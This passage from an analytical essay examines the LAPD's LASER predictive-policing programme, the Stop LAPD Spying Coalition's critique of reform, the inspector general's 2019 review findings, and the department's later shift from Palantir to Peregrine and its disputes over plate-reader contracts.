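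Linked records can also speed up an investigation. A detective with part of a plate number can search once instead of logging into several databases, and can rule out an innocent driver as quickly as find a guilty one. A digital system can record every search, which is much harder with paper files. Rules can limit what police do with the results, and Brayne (2017), in *The emergence of big data policing*, calls for revisiting criminal procedure, privacy law and regulations to protect people's rights. Before LASER ended, the LAPD proposed to stop using quality police contacts to select people, which could have directly weakened the feedback loop.

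Search logs are useful for oversight only if someone checks them for misuse. Brayne watched a detective look up a juvenile in a national database and notice how many other users had searched for the same name. The detective treated the number as a sign that other officers suspected the same person. The State Auditor found that the LAPD had not audited its staff's license plate searches.

The coalition's main answer to reformers is that police use reform to gain money and legitimacy. In its LPE Project essay, the coalition gives the example of the Vera Institute, a non-profit that promoted LASER as a model. The LAPD then used Vera's endorsement to defend the programme. A month after LASER ended, the law professor Andrew Ferguson emailed an LAPD deputy chief to suggest a "predictive policing 2.0" focused on police accountability. He also told a software vendor that such a product need not work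 differently from its existing one, only be "pitched differently".

The essay's other main example is Brian Hofer, who runs the reform group Secure Justice and supports laws that require public approval of police technology. The coalition obtained emails in which he told the LAPD that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under his model. The department later included his proposals in a request for $213 million in extra funding. The coalition calls this kind of reform "a form of counterinsurgency" because it helps the state absorb pressure from abolitionist organising.

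The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) extends the argument to oversight in general. The coalition says oversight rules rely on police to audit themselves and on officials to speak for the people surveillance harms most. It also says the rules encourage police to spend more on compliance, and are based on the assumption that communities want surveillance as long as police follow a procedure. For these reasons, it opposed the surveillance laws that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, proposed for Los Angeles and California. The coalition instead wants bans on police surveillance of people's faces, movements, associations and expression.

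Its emails are good evidence that some reformers courted the police and were willing to sell an old product under a new description, but weaker evidence that every rule must fail. The coalition got the LASER checklist through a transparency law, and according to Kazansky its demands at Police Commission meetings led to the 2018 hearing that resulted in the inspector general's review. Members say they do not accept the commission as legitimate and attend its meetings to protest and to watch police leaders. Still, a ban on tracking people's movements would also need someone outside the LAPD to check that the tracking had stopped.

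## What did the inspector general find, and what changed afterwards?

The coalition's records showed the LAPD's rules for choosing people for its list, but not how closely officers followed them. The Police Commission's inspector general, who had access to the department's database, found that police areas often ignored the rules and that most people on the list had little recorded contact with officers.

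### From a public meeting to a review

On 24 July 2018, eleven weeks after the coalition released its report, the Police Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing. Speakers included the coalition, the ACLU of Southern California, the inspector general's office and LAPD commanders. The department then told its areas to stop entering people in the chronic offender database, and in August it suspended the bulletin programme. On 14 August the commission ordered a review of LASER, PredPol and the survey company ELUCD. The commission's Office of the Inspector General completed the review on 12 March 2019.

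The inspector general's staff visited eight areas that used LASER, two in each of the city's four police bureaus, and interviewed the people who ran it. They classified all 2,250 updates that officers had entered in the database, and compared patrol time with crime figures on Palantir's dashboards. For a closer check, they selected up to five active people from each area, the two with the most points and the three with the fewest, for a total of 101. This was a good way to find errors at the extremes, but the sample wasn't representative of everyone on the list.

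### Who was on the list

The database listed 637 people when the LAPD suspended it, and 234 of them were marked active. Area staff changed a person's status by ticking a box and did not record the date, so the inspector general could not determine how long anyone had been listed.

Of the 637 people, 112 had no points, while the highest scorer had 101. Detailed scores existed for only 255 people. Among them, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Some may have had older records, since the 2017 rules counted only the previous two years. Even so, these numbers are low for a programme meant to find the most violent people in each area.

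The visits help to explain the zeros. Five of the eight areas took names from officers' informal referrals. Three areas calculated the points afterwards so that they could enter these people in the database, and two did not use the points system at all. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. The formula that the coalition attacked therefore often did not determine who was listed. This counts against describing LASER as rule by algorithm, but it supports the coalition's view that scores made police judgement look objective.

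Areas were just as inconsistent in how they used the bulletins. Nine of the 16 areas that supplied copies used the approved format, which warned that a bulletin did not justify a stop. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person, and later versions advised them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". Newton, where LASER began, supplied only four bulletins and reported that it had given none of them to officers. The LAPD supplied no bulletin for 42 of the 101 people in the closer check, and it had no policy on keeping bulletins.

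The inspector general blamed weak central oversight and sparse written rules that left terms undefined. Staff from the inspector general's office praised how carefully analysts followed crime in their areas, and thought some local departures from the rules were sensible.

### How much contact did listed people have with police?

Almost 30 percent of the people in the database had no updates, and another 18 percent had one. Officers had logged 20 or more updates for only 14 people. Even among those 14, the inspector general could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to LASER.

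About a fifth of all updates described officers trying to carry out a probation or parole check or to contact the person in some other way. They failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. Attempts at surveillance failed about as often. A third of updates recorded arrests and a seventh recorded stops, but officers rarely noted whether LASER had prompted them. For about half of all updates, the inspector general could not determine whether LASER was the cause.

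The inspector general concluded that the programme's direct impact on most listed people appeared "somewhat limited in scope". This counts against the idea that a bulletin usually led to repeated stops. But the LAPD created the database in 2017 and did not transfer all its earlier records, so the figures are of little use for judging LASER's first six years. A patrol officer who saw a man's picture in a bulletin at roll call and stopped him that afternoon might also never have entered the stop in the database. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five quality police contacts, but several had between 20 and 45, so if the feedback loop operated, it probably affected a small group heavily.

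The inspector general found one misconduct complaint that appeared to arise from a person's selection and one lower-level use of force that appeared connected to LASER. Complaints are a poor measure of harm here because four of the eight areas visited did not send people letters telling them they were on the list.

### Race and the choice of benchmark

The LAPD's database had no field for race, so the inspector general looked up the race of each of the 233 active people left after removing a duplicate. Staff then compared the list with 82,808 arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault between 2012 and 2018. The last column of the table gives approximate census figures for the city in the same period.

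| Group | Active list | Violent-crime arrests | City residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% | 9% |
| White | 15% | 12% | 28% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 14% |

The list's racial makeup looks similar to that of arrests, but Black residents' share of the list is about three and a half times their share of the city's population.

The coalition's argument about biased records gives it a reason to reject arrests as the benchmark. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest people there more readily, the arrest figures already contain the bias that the comparison is supposed to detect, and a biased list would match them closely. Population shares would reveal bias only if every group committed violent crime at the same rate. Victims' descriptions of their attackers would have been a more independent benchmark than arrests. Still, the arrest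 comparison suggests that the LAPD did not single out Black people among those it had already arrested for violence.

### Did LASER reduce crime?

The strongest claim for LASER concerned the Newton area. In a summary dated January 2018, LASER's consultancy, Justice and Security Strategies, credited the programme with cutting homicides there by 56 percent, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime overall fell 19 percent. The consultancy also compared Newton with 18 other areas and found a significant fall in violent crime only in Newton.

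A fall from 36 to 16 is probably too large to be chance alone, but the cause is not clear from these figures. LASER started in September 2011, so almost a third of the "before" year came after the launch. Homicides in a single area can also rise and fall sharply as feuds start and end. The inspector general knew of no later study of LASER, in Newton or anywhere else, although the LAPD had since extended it to 15 more areas.

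The inspector general compared 2017 with 2018 and found mixed results. Patrol time in LASER Zones rose 5 percent and violent crime there fell 5 percent, but violent crime outside the zones also fell 4 percent. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23 percent higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2 percent lower. In the last quarter, patrol time was 17 percent lower and violent crime 9 percent lower. The zones did better than the streets outside them in seven areas, and the same or worse in six.

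The patrol figures were also unreliable. Palantir's dashboard took them mainly from location devices in police cars. Of the 138,498 hours logged in 2018, 51 percent came from parked cars with nobody in them. The LAPD argued that even an empty police car deters crime. But zones in Hollenbeck, Southwest and Hollywood included police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols. The inspector general estimated that these cars contributed up to about a third of the citywide total.

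Excluding out-of-service hours, police cars spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each zone. Officers spent only about 30 minutes of that on stops, extra patrols and other activity they initiated. So little time makes it harder to attribute a fall in crime to the zones or to argue that LASER flooded them with police.

Palantir's figures for PredPol patrols were inaccurate for a different reason, which was that they depended on officers entering a code when they arrived and again when they left. For Devonshire in 2018, Palantir showed 3,877 hours, while PredPol's own system showed 901. For Harbor, Palantir showed 9 hours and PredPol showed 373.

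### The end of LASER

The inspector general advised the LAPD to write formal rules if it continued with a programme like LASER, stop requiring a minimum number of names on the list, tell people they were on it, let them appeal, and seek independent evaluations. The inspector general did not recommend ending LASER. The department was already drafting a narrower version, limited to people with a history of serious violent crime.

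Chief Michel Moore ended the whole LASER programme in April 2019, a month after the review. The coalition can fairly claim part of the credit, since the LAPD suspended the bulletins after the meeting at which its members spoke. The review then added a practical argument against LASER by finding that its records were too poor to show whether it worked. Moore dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the financial pressure of the pandemic. The department continued to use Palantir after both decisions.

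In 2019 the LAPD told the inspector general that it would move to "precision policing", which combines intensive crime analysis with neighbourhood engagement. In 2020 it announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. In a July 2020 letter to the Police Commission, the coalition objected that the new programme continued the old practice. That is a reasonable description of how the LAPD planned to use data, because it would still direct officers by analysing crime records and draw on surveillance tools such as plate readers. The coalition's evidence is weaker on the treatment of individuals, because it does not show that the LAPD introduced a new points system or a new quota of names.

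### From Palantir to Peregrine

By 2026 the LAPD was using a different platform, Peregrine, which does much the same work as Palantir's software and is made by Peregrine Technologies, a San Francisco company. A grant report in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *2022 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2026), which the commission approved in June, describes Peregrine as the department's "overarching integration platform". The grant file also lists Justice and Security Strategies among the federal advisers working with the LAPD on body-camera footage.

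In an April 2025 letter to the Police Commission, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2025) wrote that the LAPD began talks with Peregrine in 2023 about replacing Palantir and signed a contract in July 2024. The contract, the Los Angeles Police Department's *Real-Time Decision and Operations Management Platform for Public Safety Agencies* (2024), was worth $2.79 million. The LAPD paid for it with a state grant for combating organised retail theft and did not seek competing bids.

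The contract covers far more than shoplifting. Its first phase moved CompStat, the LAPD's process for reviewing crime figures with commanders, onto Peregrine. The plan was to connect sources including traffic citations, police vehicle locations and officers' field data reports, and later plate readers and video cameras. It also included generating "missions", which the LAPD had previously tracked in Palantir. Brenna Swanston (2025), in a customer story on Peregrine's website, reported that the LAPD trained more than 1,000 users in about six weeks. This fits the coalition's argument that the department's ability to join records outlasts any one programme, and that ability now appears to have outlasted Palantir as well.

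The LAPD deployed Peregrine in 2024 but may have kept using Palantir for a time, so exactly when it stopped is unclear. Switching platforms did not necessarily erase any of the department's own records, because both platforms drew on its existing databases. It is also unclear what happened to the copies in Palantir, including those that other agencies had supplied.

The Joint Regional Intelligence Center, which serves six counties, was still using Palantir's software in October 2025, when the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department sought a replacement for the "current Gotham software platform" there (*Statement of Work*, 2025). The LAPD helps to staff the centre and shares information with it, so dropping Palantir at LAPD headquarters would not by itself have kept LAPD data out of the software.

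Peregrine could also support a list like LASER's. In its proposal, the company gave the example of an alert for people who meet "a threshold for frequent offender status as defined by LAPD", though this does not show that the LAPD set such a threshold. The company also promised to log every user's actions and said the system could require a case number or reason before a plate search. But in *Public Records Request*, an exchange on MuckRock that began in late 2024, a user called "e" asked for the LAPD's policies and procedures on Peregrine, and the department replied that it had searched and found none.

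### Immigration enforcement and plate readers

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's 2025 letter was mainly about immigration. Los Angeles had passed an ordinance in December 2024 that bars the use of city resources for immigration enforcement. The coalition argued that LAPD data would reach federal agents anyway, through the regional intelligence centre, shared databases and joint task forces. For example, an officer might note a tattoo or a supposed gang link on a field interview card, and immigration agents might later use it to justify detaining someone. The coalition concluded that the LAPD could be sure of not sharing information only if it did not have it.

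The month before, Arif Alikhan had told the Police Commission on the LAPD's behalf that the ordinance largely reflected long-standing policy and that the department did not assist civil immigration enforcement. The LAPD acknowledged working on task forces with federal immigration agencies, but denied helping them make immigration arrests. The coalition's letter is good evidence that routes for sharing data exist, but it does not identify anyone whom immigration agents arrested because of an LAPD record in Palantir or Peregrine.

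The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General tested the LAPD's assurances in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), dated 10 July. At the inspector general's request, LAPD staff had checked plate searches in July 2025 for the terms "ICE" (the federal immigration enforcement agency) and "immigration". They found neither. This is only modest reassurance, because officers type much of the explanation for a search in their own words and could have described an immigration search differently. The LAPD also shares plate data with 15 other California agencies and does not regularly inspect their searches.

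The inspector general wrote that the LAPD does not use plate data for predictive policing or to forecast crime. That addresses only part of the coalition's complaint, because the coalition also objects to police being able to look up where people have been. Officers can search two years of images from Motorola and Axon cameras, and the department keeps the images for five years. The LAPD had no written agreement on how Flock Safety, a third vendor, should protect the Axon images that officers search through Flock's application. The inspector general recommended that the department suspend new cameras and new plate reader contracts until it had heard from the public and reassessed its vendors.

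The LAPD's main agreement with Flock expired in June 2026, and in July the department announced it was suspending work with the company. Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now* credited the suspension to years of pressure led by the coalition. But four days after the announcement, the Police Commission heard that the LAPD was negotiating a new contract, according to Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock Is Going On with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026). The department confirmed the talks to Fortune (2026). About 1,500 police cars already had Axon plate readers and the LAPD was still trying to keep Flock, so Atlas of Surveillance's account of a switch from Flock to Axon is too simple.
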